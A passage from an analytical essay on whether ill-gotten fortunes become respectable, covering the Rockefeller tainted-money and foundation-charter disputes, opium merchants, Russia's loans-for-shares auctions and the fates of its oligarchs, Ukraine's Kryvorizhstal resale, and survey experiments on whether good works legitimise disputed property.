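This argument is better than the one he made in March. He no longer had to prove that Rockefeller's money belonged to someone else, and his exception for secret gifts separates the use of money from the honour a donor gets by giving it. An opponent could still object that the phrase "generally believed" makes a donor's standing depend on rumour.

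Gladden had little chance of winning. About three-quarters of the board's members were businessmen, and of 189 who had answered a poll by April, 164 wanted to keep the gift and 25 to return it. The meeting tabled both his motion and a rival one that would have endorsed the board's policy. Only ten members stood to oppose the tabling, to applause. The board kept the $100,000 but later reached a tacit agreement not to take money from figures as controversial as Rockefeller, according to The Conversation. Conley counts the speech as a success, partly because some members said Gladden's principle would guide them from then on. That seems generous, since an unwritten understanding is easy to drop when the next large gift arrives, as universities have found with much later donors.

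### The charter fight and the Walsh Commission

Rockefeller's next large plan was for a foundation that could work on any subject, anywhere. According to *Democracy & Philanthropy* (Abrahamson, Hurst and Shubinski, 2013), a history the foundation itself published, his advisers asked Congress for a federal charter even though their own lawyer, Starr Murphy, thought New York would easily grant a state one. In anticipation of the charter, Rockefeller signed over 72,569 Standard Oil shares, worth more than $50 million, to trustees.

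The bill reached the Senate on 2 March 1910, and about a week later the Justice Department filed its thousand-page brief against Standard Oil in the Supreme Court. Some western senators suspected a device to protect the trusts. One worry was that if the foundation lived on income from Standard Oil shares, every college and hospital it supported would have a reason to protest when the government prosecuted the company. Senator Jacob Gallinger, who had introduced the bill, answered that an earlier Rockefeller board for education had received almost $53 million and that none of its beneficiaries had protested against the pending case. Others noticed that the charter allowed spending on anything that promoted human progress, and that the trustees might decide that monopoly promoted it. NonProfit PRO's *Philanthropy should be controversial* quotes Attorney General George Wickersham calling the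 plan "an indefinite scheme for perpetuating vast wealth".

Congress never passed the bill, and Rockefeller revoked the deed of trust. New York chartered the Rockefeller Foundation in May 1913 with little trouble, and he gave it $35 million at first and $65 million a year later, according to the Rockefeller Foundation. Murphy had offered Congress annual reports and the power to amend or repeal the charter at any time. By refusing to approve of Rockefeller, Congress also turned down that control over his money.

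Historians disagree about why Rockefeller gave money away. The Capital Research Center cites his biographers John Ensor Harr and Peter Johnson, who held that he gave only out of religious conviction, not to win public favour. He had given to charity from his first wages as a teenager, which supports their view. But his chief adviser on philanthropy, Frederick Gates, did think about public favour. Gates wanted a fight in Congress because it would make reporters notice Rockefeller's generosity, and he expected it to "raise up friends to Mr. Rockefeller" even if the bill failed. Both accounts may be right, since Rockefeller supplied the money and Gates planned the campaign.

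The new foundation soon drew criticism. In April 1914 militiamen and company guards attacked a camp of striking coal miners and their families at Ludlow, Colorado, and about twenty people died, eleven of them children. The Rockefellers were the largest owners of the main company in the strike. Some months later the foundation hired the Canadian politician William Lyon Mackenzie King to study labour relations, and critics took this as proof that a charity was doing a company's work. The federal Commission on Industrial Relations, under the lawyer Frank Walsh, opened hearings on the large foundations in January 1915. *Would Hit the Size of Foundations*, a press report from the first day, lists the Carnegie and Sage foundations as subjects alongside Rockefeller's.

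Basil Manly, the commission's research director, wrote its main report. According to *Commission on Industrial Relations*, the report compared the country's largest private fortune, about $1 billion, with the combined wealth of 2.5 million poor people who owned about $400 each. It also urged federal limits on the size and powers of foundations, but Congress did not enact them.

After Ludlow the family hired a publicity man, Ivy Lee, and John D. Rockefeller Jr. went to Colorado to meet the miners. The family's foundation concentrated on public health and medical education, and his father never attended a meeting of its board. The change in the family's standing is easiest to see in the churches. In May 1905 the satirical magazine Puck mocked the father's gifts to missions in a cartoon, preserved in the Theodore Roosevelt Center's *The gospel according to "St. John"*. Twenty-five years later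 Riverside Church opened in New York, paid for with the son's money, and people nicknamed it the "Rockefellers' Church". Time's *To the Northern Baptist Convention* put the family's recorded gifts to Baptist bodies from 1923, together with the cost of the church, at almost $28 million. One grandson became governor of Arkansas, and another became governor of New York and then vice president.

### The opium partners of Russell and Company

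An earlier group of American merchants became respectable with much less effort. Russell and Company, founded in Canton in 1824, was the largest American firm in the opium trade with China. Selling opium there was smuggling under Chinese law, but the partners broke no American law. One partner, Warren Delano Jr., did not defend the trade on moral grounds but insisted that as business it was fair and honourable, and no worse than importing brandy.

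In 1839 the Chinese authorities forced foreign merchants in Canton to surrender their opium, and Britain went to war over it. The United States agreed in an 1844 treaty not to protect citizens whom China caught dealing in the drug, but this left enforcement to China, which had just lost the war. The partners kept their profits and took them back to the United States.

They invested much of the money in respectable businesses. John Murray Forbes put his own money and his friends' into railroads in Michigan and Illinois. John Cleve Green gave heavily to Princeton. Abiel Abbot Low's son Seth became president of Columbia University and mayor of New York, and he built Columbia's main library in his father's memory. Delano, Franklin Roosevelt's grandfather, lost most of his first fortune in the panic of 1857 and went back to China to make another.

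These men faced nothing like the dispute in Seattle, probably because the people their trade harmed lived in China and could not testify before an American legislature, write for McClure's or sit on the board of an American college. Rockefeller's ruined competitors lived in Ohio and Pennsylvania, and one of their daughters became a journalist. American attitudes to opium also hardened only after most of the partners had died. Fortunes like theirs are probably the easiest kind to make respectable, and gifts play little part in it.

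### The revisionist case

Matthew Josephson's *The Robber Barons* (1934) established the popular view of these businessmen as plunderers. Later historians and economists have argued that much of the wealth, especially Rockefeller's, came from selling a better product for less. The price of kerosene fell by roughly two-thirds between 1870 and the mid-1880s, while Standard's share of refining rose to about 90%. Alfred Chandler, in *Scale and Scope* (1990), describes how the company closed small plants, concentrated its refining in a few very large ones and cut the cost of a gallon from about 1.5 cents to about half a cent. John McGee reviewed the antitrust trial record for a 1958 article and found little evidence for the famous charge that Standard ruined competitors by selling below cost, which was usually more expensive than buying them.

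The revisionists also defend the rebates. In 1870 Standard promised the Lake Shore railroad sixty carloads of oil a day in return for a lower rate. The steady traffic let the railroad run full trains carrying only oil and turn its cars round far faster, so the discount may have reflected a real saving.

That explanation does not cover the drawbacks, because a railroad saves nothing by paying one refiner for each barrel that another ships. The payment makes sense only as a way of hurting the competitor. Elizabeth Granitz and Benjamin Klein argued in 1996 that Standard grew dominant largely by policing a cartel among the railroads, which charged its competitors more in return. Falling kerosene prices don't settle the dispute, because crude oil was getting cheaper too and kerosene prices might have fallen as far with several refiners competing. Both sides can be partly right, since Standard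 was very efficient and also cheated.

The revisionist case is weaker for the other two men. Burton Folsom, one of its strongest advocates, separates entrepreneurs who won customers from those who relied on political favours, and he puts the Central Pacific in the second group. In his 1986 biography of Gould, Maury Klein credits him with building up several railroads after he left the Erie and blames the newspapers for much of the legend, but Klein does not present the events of 1868 as honest.

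If the revisionists are mostly right about Standard Oil, Rockefeller's fortune was largely legitimate and he outlived a bad reputation. In that case, his example is weak evidence about whether people who stole their money outright can become respectable.

### Fisk, Drew and the missing names

Of the three directors who fought Vanderbilt for the Erie, only Gould died rich. A rival for Fisk's mistress shot him dead in 1872. Drew had promised a Methodist seminary in New Jersey an endowment of $250,000 but had paid only the interest, so the seminary lost the principal when he went bankrupt in 1876. It kept his name anyway and is now Drew University, so visitors may assume that his fortune survived.

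One in three can't be treated as a success rate, because people remember the Erie fight for being spectacular. A better sample would be the shareholders of the South Improvement Company, or the contractors on every railroad that took federal bonds.

Famous cases also make it hard to tell why some fortunes became respectable and others didn't. Rockefeller gave away more than $500 million and Gould gave little, but they differed in other ways too. Gould died at 56, while Rockefeller lived to 97 and outlived most of the refiners he had driven out. Rockefeller's son left business to run the family's giving, while Gould's eldest son lost control of most of the railroads he inherited. Standard Oil's product lit people's houses and later ran their cars. Any of these differences, or several together, might explain why Rockefeller's fortune became more respectable than Gould's.

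By 1905 Rockefeller had founded the University of Chicago and a medical research institute, but ministers still called his money tainted. His gifts had not made him respectable by then, though he might have been more hated without them. Experiments can test more directly whether giving improves a donor's reputation, at least over the short time they last.

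## Auction, company and career records from Russia and Ukraine

Economists have come close to tracing, one by one, how many of post-Soviet Russia's leading businessmen kept their money. They have auction prices, company accounts and published rankings of the leading businessmen of the 1990s, and they can follow the people listed whether or not they prospered. Nobody has traced the shareholders of the South Improvement Company in this way.

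### How loans for shares worked

In 1995 the Russian government was desperate for cash. It had budgeted for about $1.9 billion from privatisation that year but had raised only about $36 million by September. Parliament had forbidden it to privatise its stakes in oil companies. To get round the ban, the banker Vladimir Potanin suggested that the government borrow against the shares instead of selling them.

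*"Loans for Shares" Revisited* (Treisman, 2010) reconstructs what followed. The government put up a block of shares in a company, usually less than half, as collateral and auctioned the right to lend against it. The winner made the loan and managed the shares in trust. If the government had not repaid the loan by September 1996, the winner could auction the shares and keep 30% of any profit. The government did not repay, and the lenders sold the shares, usually to themselves.

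The original list had 43 companies, but managers got most of them removed. Of the 16 left, four attracted no bids. The other 12 brought in loans of about $800 million.

The auctions were rigged. The government appointed a commercial banker to run each sale. According to Guriev and Rachinsky, he usually excluded outside bidders and awarded himself the stake for slightly more than a very low reserve price. The first auction, for 40% of the oil company Surgutneftegaz, took place in the Siberian town of Surgut on a day when the local airport was closed. The organisers barred one of the three bidders over its paperwork, and the company's own pension fund won. More than once at later auctions, a disqualified bidder tore open his envelope to show that he had offered tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars more than the winner.

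The timetable also suited President Boris Yeltsin, who faced an election in June 1996. The lenders would get the shares only after the vote, and the Communist candidate, Gennady Zyuganov, seemed likely to cancel the whole scheme if he won. Treisman doubts that Yeltsin needed to buy the bankers' support, since businessmen who had won nothing also backed him. He is more puzzled that the government did not redeem the shares after Yeltsin's victory. It could have repaid the $800 million and earned more by reselling the shares to the highest bidder. Critics suspect bribery, but no specific allegation has emerged, even though two of the oligarchs later used their newspapers and television stations against the ministers responsible. Treisman guesses that the ministers were too busy keeping Yeltsin alive through heart surgery to confront the bankers.

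### How cheap the shares were

To measure how cheaply the stakes were sold, Treisman compared what the state received for each one with its value on the Moscow stock market in October 1995, just before the auctions. He repeated the comparison using prices from August and September 1996, when the government could still have repaid the loans.

| Company | Stake | Winner | State received ($ million) | Discount, October 1995 prices | Discount, August–September 1996 prices |
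|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norilsk Nickel | 38% | Vladimir Potanin | 230 | 13% | 28% |
| Sibneft (oil) | 51% | Boris Berezovsky | 107 | 16% | 53% |
| Yukos (oil) | 45% | Mikhail Khodorkovsky | 160 | 45% | 46% |
| Surgutneftegaz (oil) | 40% | Its managers, through the pension fund | 88 | 69% | 89% |
| LUKoil (oil) | 5% | Its managers | 41 | 89% | 88% |

At the 1995 prices, Potanin, Berezovsky and Khodorkovsky together paid about $185 million less than their shares were worth. The managers of LUKoil and Surgutneftegaz, Soviet-era "red directors" buying into companies they already ran, paid $542 million less than theirs were worth. The Surgutneftegaz part of that discount is probably too high, because the calculation leaves out $227 million of the company's overdue taxes that the winner also had to pay. But the LUKoil managers' discount alone, about $342 million, was larger than the three oligarchs'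 combined, so Treisman's conclusion that the old managers did best still holds.

He considers the oligarchs' discounts ordinary. Governments elsewhere sold shares in state companies at an average of about 34% below the market price, and in Malaysia the average discount was 57%. The buyers also took heavy risks. Khodorkovsky put Yukos's debts at $3 billion. When Berezovsky looked for foreign partners to bid for Sibneft, the investor George Soros reportedly advised him to stay out, predicting that the Communists would win and Berezovsky would lose everything.

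The true discounts were probably larger. A stock-market price is the price of a small holding, and small shareholders in Russia in 1995 could expect the controlling owner to cheat them. A controlling block was therefore worth more per share than the market price, and the Sibneft stake was an outright majority. The torn-open envelopes also suggest that somebody would have paid more, though Treisman notes real doubts about whether some of those bidders had the cash. The gain from underpricing in these auctions went to the people running the sale or their friends, whereas in an ordinary government share offering it goes to whoever applied for shares.

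Still, the low price accounts for only a small part of the later fortunes. Treisman calculates that $150 million spread across the Russian stock market in November 1995 would have grown to $5.2 billion by May 2008. Yukos was worth less at the end of 1999 than when the auctions began, and an owner who sold then would have lost money. The winners were lucky to hold Russian shares through the boom that followed. But hardly anyone in Russia had $150 million to invest in 1995, and the auctions determined who would own these companies when prices rose.

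### What the new owners did with the companies

The harshest critics thought the winners would loot the companies they had bought. In *Russian Privatization and Corporate Governance*, the legal scholars Bernard Black, Reinier Kraakman and Anna Tarassova called them crooks who had "transferred their skimming talents to the enterprises they acquired" and used the money to corrupt the government further. Joseph Stiglitz wrote that the companies were left close to bankruptcy while the oligarchs' bank accounts filled up.

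Treisman agrees with them about the first three years or so. Khodorkovsky, Potanin and Berezovsky began by increasing their own stakes, and broke or at least bent the law to do it. One method was to issue new shares that diluted other people's holdings, as Gould and his friends had done to Vanderbilt at the Erie.

Between 1999 and 2003, however, output rose by 62% at the three oil companies sold to oligarchs (Yukos, Sibneft and Sidanko), 46% at the two that went to red directors, and 15% at three state-owned companies. From 1996 to 2001, reported profits rose 36-fold at Yukos and tenfold at Sibneft, although the price of oil rose only from $21 to $24 a barrel.

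The profit figures are the weakest part of this evidence. Russian oil companies often sold their oil cheaply to trading firms, so some of the profit appeared in the traders' accounts. If an owner stops doing this, reported profit jumps even if the wells produce no more oil. Output in barrels is a better measure. All the companies faced the same world oil price, so the price alone is unlikely to explain why one group grew four times as fast as another. But the comparison covers only eight companies. In 1996 the oligarchs' oil companies also had lower revenue per worker than the rest. This counts against the suspicion that the oligarchs had picked the best companies, but it also means that these companies had more room to catch up.

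Guriev and Rachinsky ran a broader test on about 1,000 industrial firms. They compared each firm's output growth from 2001 to 2002, adjusting for changes in its workforce and equipment and for its industry and region. Productivity grew about 8 percentage points faster in oligarchs' firms, and 11 points faster in foreign-owned firms, than in those of other private Russian owners. They found no significant difference between oligarchs and other owners in earlier years. They urge caution because they recorded ownership only once, in the summer of 2003. The oligarchs may have bought firms that were about to grow anyway, and political connections may explain part of the advantage.

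Owners in Hoff and Stiglitz's model choose between building up a company and stripping its assets, but these owners did both. They took what they could from other shareholders until they owned nearly all of the company. Then they invested, partly because they hoped to sell shares to foreigners, who would pay more for a company with audited accounts and independent directors. Berezovsky behaved differently at Aeroflot, the state airline, where he influenced the managers but did not own the company. Its assets shrank between 1997 and 2002. Treisman concludes that the oligarchs stripped companies they only influenced and looked after the ones they owned. If he is right, an owner with a doubtful title can still be secure enough to invest.

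### How much the oligarchs owned

In 1996 Berezovsky told the Financial Times that he and six other bankers controlled half of the Russian economy. Treisman added up the revenues of the seven men's main industrial companies and got about 6% of national income, or perhaps 15% on the most generous assumptions. He thinks the boast spread because it impressed officials and investment partners, and gave the Communists a villain and foreign journalists a simple story.

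By 2003 a few private groups controlled much of Russia's big business. Guriev and Rachinsky used a World Bank survey whose researchers had traced the ownership of about 1,700 large firms through offshore companies and subsidiaries to the final owners. Twenty-two private groups controlled 42% of the jobs and 39% of the sales in that sample. These percentages do not describe the whole economy, because the survey covered only the biggest firms in the biggest industries. The ten largest families or groups owned 60% of the stock market by value, a larger share than in any other country with comparable data. Indonesia came closest, with 58% in the last years of President Suharto's rule.

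Most of these owners had nothing to do with loans for shares. Some had managed Soviet factories and kept them. Others had traded in the late 1980s, when the same goods had a low state price and a much higher market price, and later used the profits to buy companies. The founders of the juice and dairy company Wimm-Bill-Dann borrowed $50,000 in 1992 and leased one production line in a Moscow dairy. Of the 87 Russians on Forbes magazine's list of billionaires in 2008, Treisman connects only eight with the 1995–96 auctions.

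In a July 2003 poll, 88% of Russians said that all large fortunes had been made illegally, and 77% wanted the state to reconsider privatisation in part or in full. A man who had built a juice business was therefore under much the same suspicion as one who had run his own auction for a nickel mine, and a politician who moved against either could expect public approval.

### What happened to 296 tycoons

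Braguinsky compiled a list that can be used to calculate a success rate. He started with the 176 people who appeared in 37 rankings of leading Russian businesspeople between 1995 and 1999. He then added 120 partners and hidden owners whose importance had become clear only later. He excluded anyone who rose after 1999, and he followed all 296 careers to the end of 2006.

By then 158 of the owners, or 53%, no longer controlled their assets. In 28 cases the owner had died or retired voluntarily, or the reason was unclear. The other 130 were expropriations by the government, rivals or the owner's partners.

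The average risk of expropriation was 5% a year, the figure used earlier to value the cement works. Even a modest yearly risk adds up quickly: an owner who faces a 5% risk every year for twelve years has a 54% chance (0.95¹²) of escaping expropriation. In Braguinsky's list, 166 people, or 56%, were never expropriated. The close match does not confirm the estimate, since both numbers come from the same careers. Some of those who escaped expropriation had died or retired by the end of 2006, leaving 138 people, or 47%, still in place.

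The risk of expropriation was about the same under Yeltsin as under Vladimir Putin, who took over in 2000, but the losers were more often treated harshly under Putin. Braguinsky calls an expropriation "ostracism" if the owner lost his assets in a bitter fight, sometimes with armed guards storming the premises, or if arrest, forced exile or an assassination attempt followed. Just over 20% of expropriations under Yeltsin met this definition, compared with more than half under Putin.

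The victims also changed. Under Yeltsin, 63% of the expropriated were insiders, people who owed their start to senior Soviet posts or to someone who had held one. Newer businessmen with better connections to the president took over their companies. Under Putin, the insiders' share fell to 41%. Braguinsky also identified Yeltsin's most active backers, mainly from the orders in which the president thanked 553 people for their help in the 1996 campaign. Under Yeltsin, these backers faced about the same risk of expropriation as anyone else, 27% against 26% over the period. Under Putin, their risk rose to 44%, against 30% for the rest, as the theory of political favour predicts when a ruler leaves.

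Jewish businessmen fared worst. Under Putin they made up 20% of those who were expropriated but 48% of those who were ostracised, and no Jewish businessman who lost his assets was allowed to retire in peace. Braguinsky raises the possibility that the authorities had singled them out from the start.

Owners who were more open about their incomes seem to have been safer under Putin. Braguinsky had access to Moscow tax records, in which one owner of the country's largest oil company had declared $1,220 from it for 1999. (A court later convicted him of concealing about $4.5 million.) The estimated risk of expropriation was 53% for the owners who declared least and 24% for those who declared most. Braguinsky could not tell whether the government was punishing tax evasion or the owners who felt most threatened were hiding money abroad in response.

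Anyone whom rivals killed or ruined before 1995, in the most violent years, had little chance of getting onto the list. The 120 names added later may over-represent people who lasted long enough for their ownership to become public. Some of the 296 managed state companies, so for them expropriation could mean losing a job rather than a fortune.

Braguinsky recorded who kept control of a business, so 47% is also not the share of illicit fortunes that became respectable. An owner can keep control while most of the country despises him. Conversely, 85 of the 130 expropriated owners were neither punished nor forced out in a bitter fight, and some of them presumably lived well on money they had already moved abroad.

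### Khodorkovsky and Yukos

Khodorkovsky's oil company, Yukos, was the greatest success of loans for shares until the state destroyed it. When his bank, Menatep, lent against the Yukos shares in 1995, a network of Chechen gangsters was selling the oil from the company's main production unit, Yuganskneftegaz. He got rid of them and then turned on the minority shareholders, including the investor Kenneth Dart, who owned about 12% of three Yukos subsidiaries. Yukos used tricks to shrink Dart's holding, while Khodorkovsky accused him of blocking the company's reorganisation to get himself bought out at an inflated price. They eventually settled.

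Khodorkovsky then set out to make Yukos acceptable to investors. He hired twenty executives from French, American and other foreign firms and brought in Western oil-service companies to raise output. Yukos published accounts to international standards and became known as one of the best-governed companies in Russia. Its market value rose more than fifty-fold between the end of 1996 and the end of 2003, while the Russian market roughly tripled. Investors knew how he had acquired the company and how he had treated Dart, but they bought the shares anyway, probably because he now owned so much of Yukos that he gained more from a high share price than from cheating them.

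He had control, title and willing counterparties, but political tolerance came with conditions. On 28 July 2000 Putin met the leading oligarchs and offered them what Guriev and Rachinsky describe as a pact. If they paid their taxes and did not use their money against him in politics, he would not reopen the privatisations. The pact could not be put in writing, but in a poll a week later 57% of Russians had heard of it. Putin's threat to reopen the privatisations was believable because most voters would have been glad to see the oligarchs lose everything.

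In 2003 Khodorkovsky openly criticised corruption in Putin's administration and gave money to opposition parties. Guriev and Rachinsky suggest that he may not have thought this broke the pact, because he was not challenging Putin himself. Police arrested him that October. The charges included tax evasion and fraud in the 1994 privatisation of a fertiliser company, so prosecutors did use the origins of his fortune against him once he had fallen out of favour. Within about a year Yukos shares were trading at a fifth of their earlier price, even though the oil price was at a record high. The state auctioned Yuganskneftegaz in December 2004 to collect back taxes, and the state oil company Rosneft soon owned it. Khodorkovsky spent ten years in custody before Putin pardoned him in 2013, and he did not get his company back.

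The auction is hard to blame for the outcome, because the other winners had much the same legal claim to their companies. Potanin, who had invented the scheme, stayed on good terms with the Kremlin and kept Norilsk Nickel. Berezovsky quarrelled with Putin, sold his Russian assets under pressure and went into exile. Roman Abramovich, his junior partner in Sibneft, kept the company and later sold it to state-controlled Gazprom. Three or four careers can't prove much, but in this group an owner's relations with the president mattered far more than how he had acquired his shares.

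Guriev and Rachinsky thought the obvious way out for such an owner was to sell a large stake to a reputable foreign company, since the Russian state would find it harder to expropriate foreigners. Selling early would bring in very little, but an owner who waited to get a good price until he had cleaned up the company risked losing it first. Khodorkovsky waited, and he was discussing a sale with American oil companies in the months before his arrest.

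Keeping to the pact still cost owners money. In 2003 the Kremlin restored a palace near St Petersburg for about $300 million, although a private firm had offered to do the work for $56 million. Oligarchs funded the restoration with "voluntary" donations of $10 million each, and some complained anonymously that they could not refuse.

### Kryvorizhstal

In Ukraine a new government took back a badly sold company and resold it, which gives a rare second price for the same asset. In 2004 the state had sold 93% of Kryvorizhstal, the country's largest steelworks, for about $800 million to a group controlled by Rinat Akhmetov, Ukraine's richest man, and Viktor Pinchuk, son-in-law of President Leonid Kuchma. The conditions of the sale favoured companies already producing in Ukraine, and the authorities passed over a foreign offer of about $1.5 billion.

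That winter, the Orange Revolution, a series of mass protests against a rigged presidential election, brought Kuchma's opponents to power. Courts cancelled the sale, and in October 2005 the state auctioned the steelworks again, live on television. Mittal Steel, then the world's largest steelmaker, won with a bid of about $4.8 billion.

The second price was six times the first, partly because a year and a half had passed and foreigners had become much keener on Ukraine after the revolution. The rejected offer of 2004 is a better guide to how much Akhmetov and Pinchuk underpaid. They got a discount of nearly half compared with that offer, about the same as Khodorkovsky's on Yukos. Treisman had to estimate the Russian discounts from the price of small shareholdings, whereas this figure is based on what another steel company was prepared to pay for control.

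Akhmetov and Pinchuk lost the steelworks because the president who had favoured them was gone. Yeltsin's backers were at greater risk after 2000 for the same reason. But the new government did not jail Akhmetov and Pinchuk or take their other companies, and although it had talked of reviewing many privatisations, it reversed hardly any other large ones. Pinchuk later opened a contemporary art museum in Kyiv and hosted conferences for Western politicians, so an owner can evidently lose his most notorious asset and still become respectable with the rest.

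### Russian billionaires after 2006

Braguinsky's records stop at the end of 2006. *Russia's Billionaires* (Treisman 2016) uses the Forbes lists to follow Russian billionaires to 2015. Of the 17 Russians on the list in 2003, 11 (65%) were still on it twelve years later. That is somewhat more than the 54% that a 5% yearly risk of dropping off would imply, though the difference means little with so few people. Russians who had become billionaires before 2008 were more likely to stay billionaires than their American counterparts.

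The reasons Russians dropped off the list changed after 2005. Nine lost their billions between 2000 and 2005, all because the government expropriated them through prosecutions or legal threats. Six were shareholders in Yukos and three in Gazprom. Over the next ten years 63 more fell off the list, and Treisman found significant state pressure in only two cases. Many of the others seem to have dropped off because of the financial crisis of 2008–09 or the fall in the oil price and the rouble in 2014–15.

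This could mean that property had become safer, or that owners had learned from the Yukos case not to offend the authorities. Guriev and Rachinsky had predicted in 2005 that expropriation would mostly remain a threat, while officials took some of the oligarchs' profits through bribes and donations. The count also misses large losses that left the owner a billionaire. Vladimir Yevtushenkov is not counted as a loss, although his fortune fell from $9 billion to $2.8 billion after the authorities pressed him to give up the oil company Bashneft.

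The calm ended with the nationalisations that followed the invasion of Ukraine. According to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Billionaires Face a Dilemma* (2026), rich Russians could once escape the system by living in London or on a yacht, but now they are stuck with the Kremlin. They want more reliable institutions but are not prepared to fight for them, having kept out of politics for 25 years on Putin's orders. They also have reason to fear a democratic government, which would almost certainly face demands to redistribute large fortunes because much of the public still considers them illegitimate.

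## Survey experiments on whether good works repair a bad title

By the mid-2000s several large Russian business groups were advertising their good works. Frye (2006), in *Original Sin, Good Works, and Property Rights in Russia*, cites Vladimir Potanin's holding company Interros and the steel group Evraz. In the tainted-money dispute of 1905, Washington Gladden had feared that a public gift would bring honour to a dishonest giver. Frye measured something close to this by asking Russian managers about a hypothetical owner.

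### Frye's imaginary factory

In February 2005 Frye asked 660 businesspeople to consider a factory that had passed from the state to a private owner. In some versions the new owner provided public goods, meaning services that anyone in the region could use, and in others he provided none. He also ran the factory either well or badly. The working-paper version of *Original Sin, Good Works, and Property Rights in Russia* (Frye 2005) describes this second good work as investing in the firm. Each respondent then said whether a court should review the privatisation if it had involved major violations of the law, and whether it should if the violations had been minor.

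Frye randomly assigned the version each manager heard, so if fewer of those who heard about a generous owner wanted a review, the cause was either the generosity or chance.

The Russian economist Rostislav Kapeliushnikov reprints Frye's results in *Собственность без легитимности?* (2008), giving the share of managers who chose "yes" or "probably yes" from four possible answers about a court review.

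| The new owner | Major violations | Minor violations |
|---|---|---|
| provides public goods and runs the factory well | 48.0% | 22.8% |
| provides public goods but runs it badly | 61.5% | 33.5% |
| runs it well but provides no public goods | 69.0% | 33.1% |
| does neither | 71.8% | 36.2% |

The illegality had the largest effect. On average, major violations raised the share of respondents who wanted a review by 31 percentage points compared with minor ones, while public goods lowered it by 11 points and good management by about 8. More respondents wanted a review when the owner had committed major violations but provided public goods and managed well (48%) than when the owner had committed minor violations and done neither (36%).

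Good works helped most in combination. After major violations, good management alone made a difference of 3 points and public goods alone about 10, but the two together made a difference of 24. Perhaps the managers thought that an owner who only ran his factory well was just enriching himself, and that one who funded public goods while running his factory into the ground was offering a bribe. Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. If the four groups were about equal in size, each had about 165 people, and chance could easily produce a gap of 10 points between two of them, but 24 points is too large a gap to explain that way.

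Kapeliushnikov concludes that good works can soften the public's rejection of an owner but can't turn it into acceptance. The table doesn't fully support this. When an owner who had committed major violations had also done both good works, support for a review fell from 72% to 48%, so a narrow majority would have left him alone. Frye counts anyone who opposes a review as accepting the privatisation, which he calls a minimalist test. A manager might oppose a court case only because he thinks court cases are bad for business, and still not respect the owner.

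The comparison between major and minor violations is also weaker than the rest of the experiment. Frye randomised only the good works, because he had too few respondents to divide them into eight groups. Every manager judged both kinds of violation, one after the other, and people who answer two similar questions in a row probably feel they should answer them differently.

Frye repeated the experiment in October 2006 with a representative sample of the Russian public, and this time he also randomised the severity of the violations. Severity mattered when the owner provided no public goods, but when he did provide them, Frye found no significant difference between major and minor violations. This result is more favourable to a generous owner than the managers' answers were, though a difference can fail to reach significance because the groups are small. Ordinary Russians also considered privatised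 property less legitimate than the managers had, so public goods may have closed the gap between serious and minor offenders without making either acceptable.

Whether a serious breach of the law outweighs good works therefore depends on whose opinion counts. It outweighed both good works together among managers, but may not have among the public as long as the owner provided something for the region. Frye also found some evidence that younger managers were more willing than older ones to reward an owner for good works and punish him for bad ones.

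### A squatter's plot in Benin

The political scientists Raymond Duch and Harvey Palmer had tried a similar method with 1,513 respondents in Benin in 2000. According to Kapeliushnikov, they described a man called Michel whose land the authorities had decided to take. Michel had either acquired the plot lawfully or squatted on it after finding it abandoned. In the five years since, he had either improved it or left it alone. The authorities wanted it for either a neighbourhood water tower or the ruling party's headquarters.

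Kapeliushnikov finds the same ranking in both countries: obeying the rules matters most by far, followed by public goods and then productive use. That ranking holds for one of the questions Duch and Palmer asked, whether Michel had an absolute right to the land. A lawful purchase raised the share who thought he did by about 42 percentage points on average, while the planned use of the land changed it by 18 and his improvements changed it by 6.

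People answered differently when asked whether they disagreed with the decision to take the land. Lawful purchase then changed the share who disagreed by about 30 points, and the authorities' purpose changed it by about 33. When the party wanted the land for its headquarters, 54% objected to taking it from a squatter who had improved it. Only 33% objected to taking idle land from its lawful owner for a water tower. The two experiments are also less alike than Kapeliushnikov suggests, because the owner provided the public goods in Russia and the state provided them in Benin.

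This is some comfort to an owner with a bad title, because people who would never say he deserves his property may still oppose officials who try to seize it, if they think those officials want it for themselves. The Russian state's recent nationalisations raise the same issue, because the public can ask who ends up with the companies.

### What 28,000 people wanted done

A much larger survey than Frye's asked about real companies instead of an imaginary factory. In the autumn of 2006, interviewers for the World Bank and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development spoke to about 1,000 people in each of 28 post-communist countries. They asked, among other things, "In your opinion, what should be done with most privatized companies?" Frye and three other economists and political scientists analysed the replies in *Everyone Hates Privatization, but Why?* (Denisova, Eller and colleagues,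 2011).

| What should happen to most privatised companies | Average of 28 countries | Russia | Ukraine | Czech Republic | Estonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current owners keep them, with no change | 19.4% | 18.5% | 12.6% | 24.6% | 44.4% |
| Current owners keep them if they pay what the assets are worth | 34.8% | 31.5% | 31.9% | 50.6% | 22.6% |
| The state takes them back and sells them again more transparently | 16.7% | 13.3% | 12.5% | 11.8% | 10.7% |
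| The state takes them back and keeps them | 29.0% | 36.7% | 43.0% | 13.0% | 22.4% |

About 81% of people wanted some change to privatisation, and about 71% wanted the companies to end up in private hands. Most of them objected to how the present owners had acquired the companies, or to what they had paid, and did not want to return to state ownership. Russia was close to the average. No country had a majority that accepted privatisation as it stood, even where it had a much better reputation than in Russia.

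How hostile people appear towards the present owners depends on how one counts the 35% who would let them stay for a price. In 2011 Denisova and colleagues counted this group as wanting privatisation revised. In *Who Wants To Revise Privatization?* (2009), Denisova, Eller and colleagues had counted them as not wanting it revised, because support for a payment might reflect only a wish for higher taxes. Support for taking the companies away averaged 46.7%, with majorities in 11 of the 28 countries, and ranged from 24.8% in the Czech Republic to 67.8% in Azerbaijan.

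Denisova and colleagues point out other faults in the question. It refers to "most" companies, so a respondent had to give one answer for both a steelworks and a bakery. It does not say how much the owners would have to pay. Nobody first asked people whether they wanted anything done. The 2009 and 2011 papers argue that offering "no change" as the first answer partly makes up for this, but an earlier version from 2007 lists "no change" last.

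That earlier version, *Who Wants to Revise Privatization and Why?* (Denisova, Eller and colleagues, 2007), compares the answers with economic growth. The region had grown by an average of 6.8% a year over the previous five years, mostly because of private firms, but people in the fastest-growing countries were not the most forgiving. The managers Frye surveyed also gave an owner little credit for running his factory well unless he did something for the region too.

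Some of the hostility had to do with respondents' own lives, and an owner can't do much about that by endowing a museum. People who had suffered hardship since the end of communism, such as cutting back on food, selling belongings or taking a pay cut, were more likely to want privatisation revised. Denisova and colleagues link this partly to a belief that privatisation had been unfair. Older people and those whose skills suited a planned economy also wanted revision, but mainly because they preferred state ownership.

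### Why rich Russians objected too

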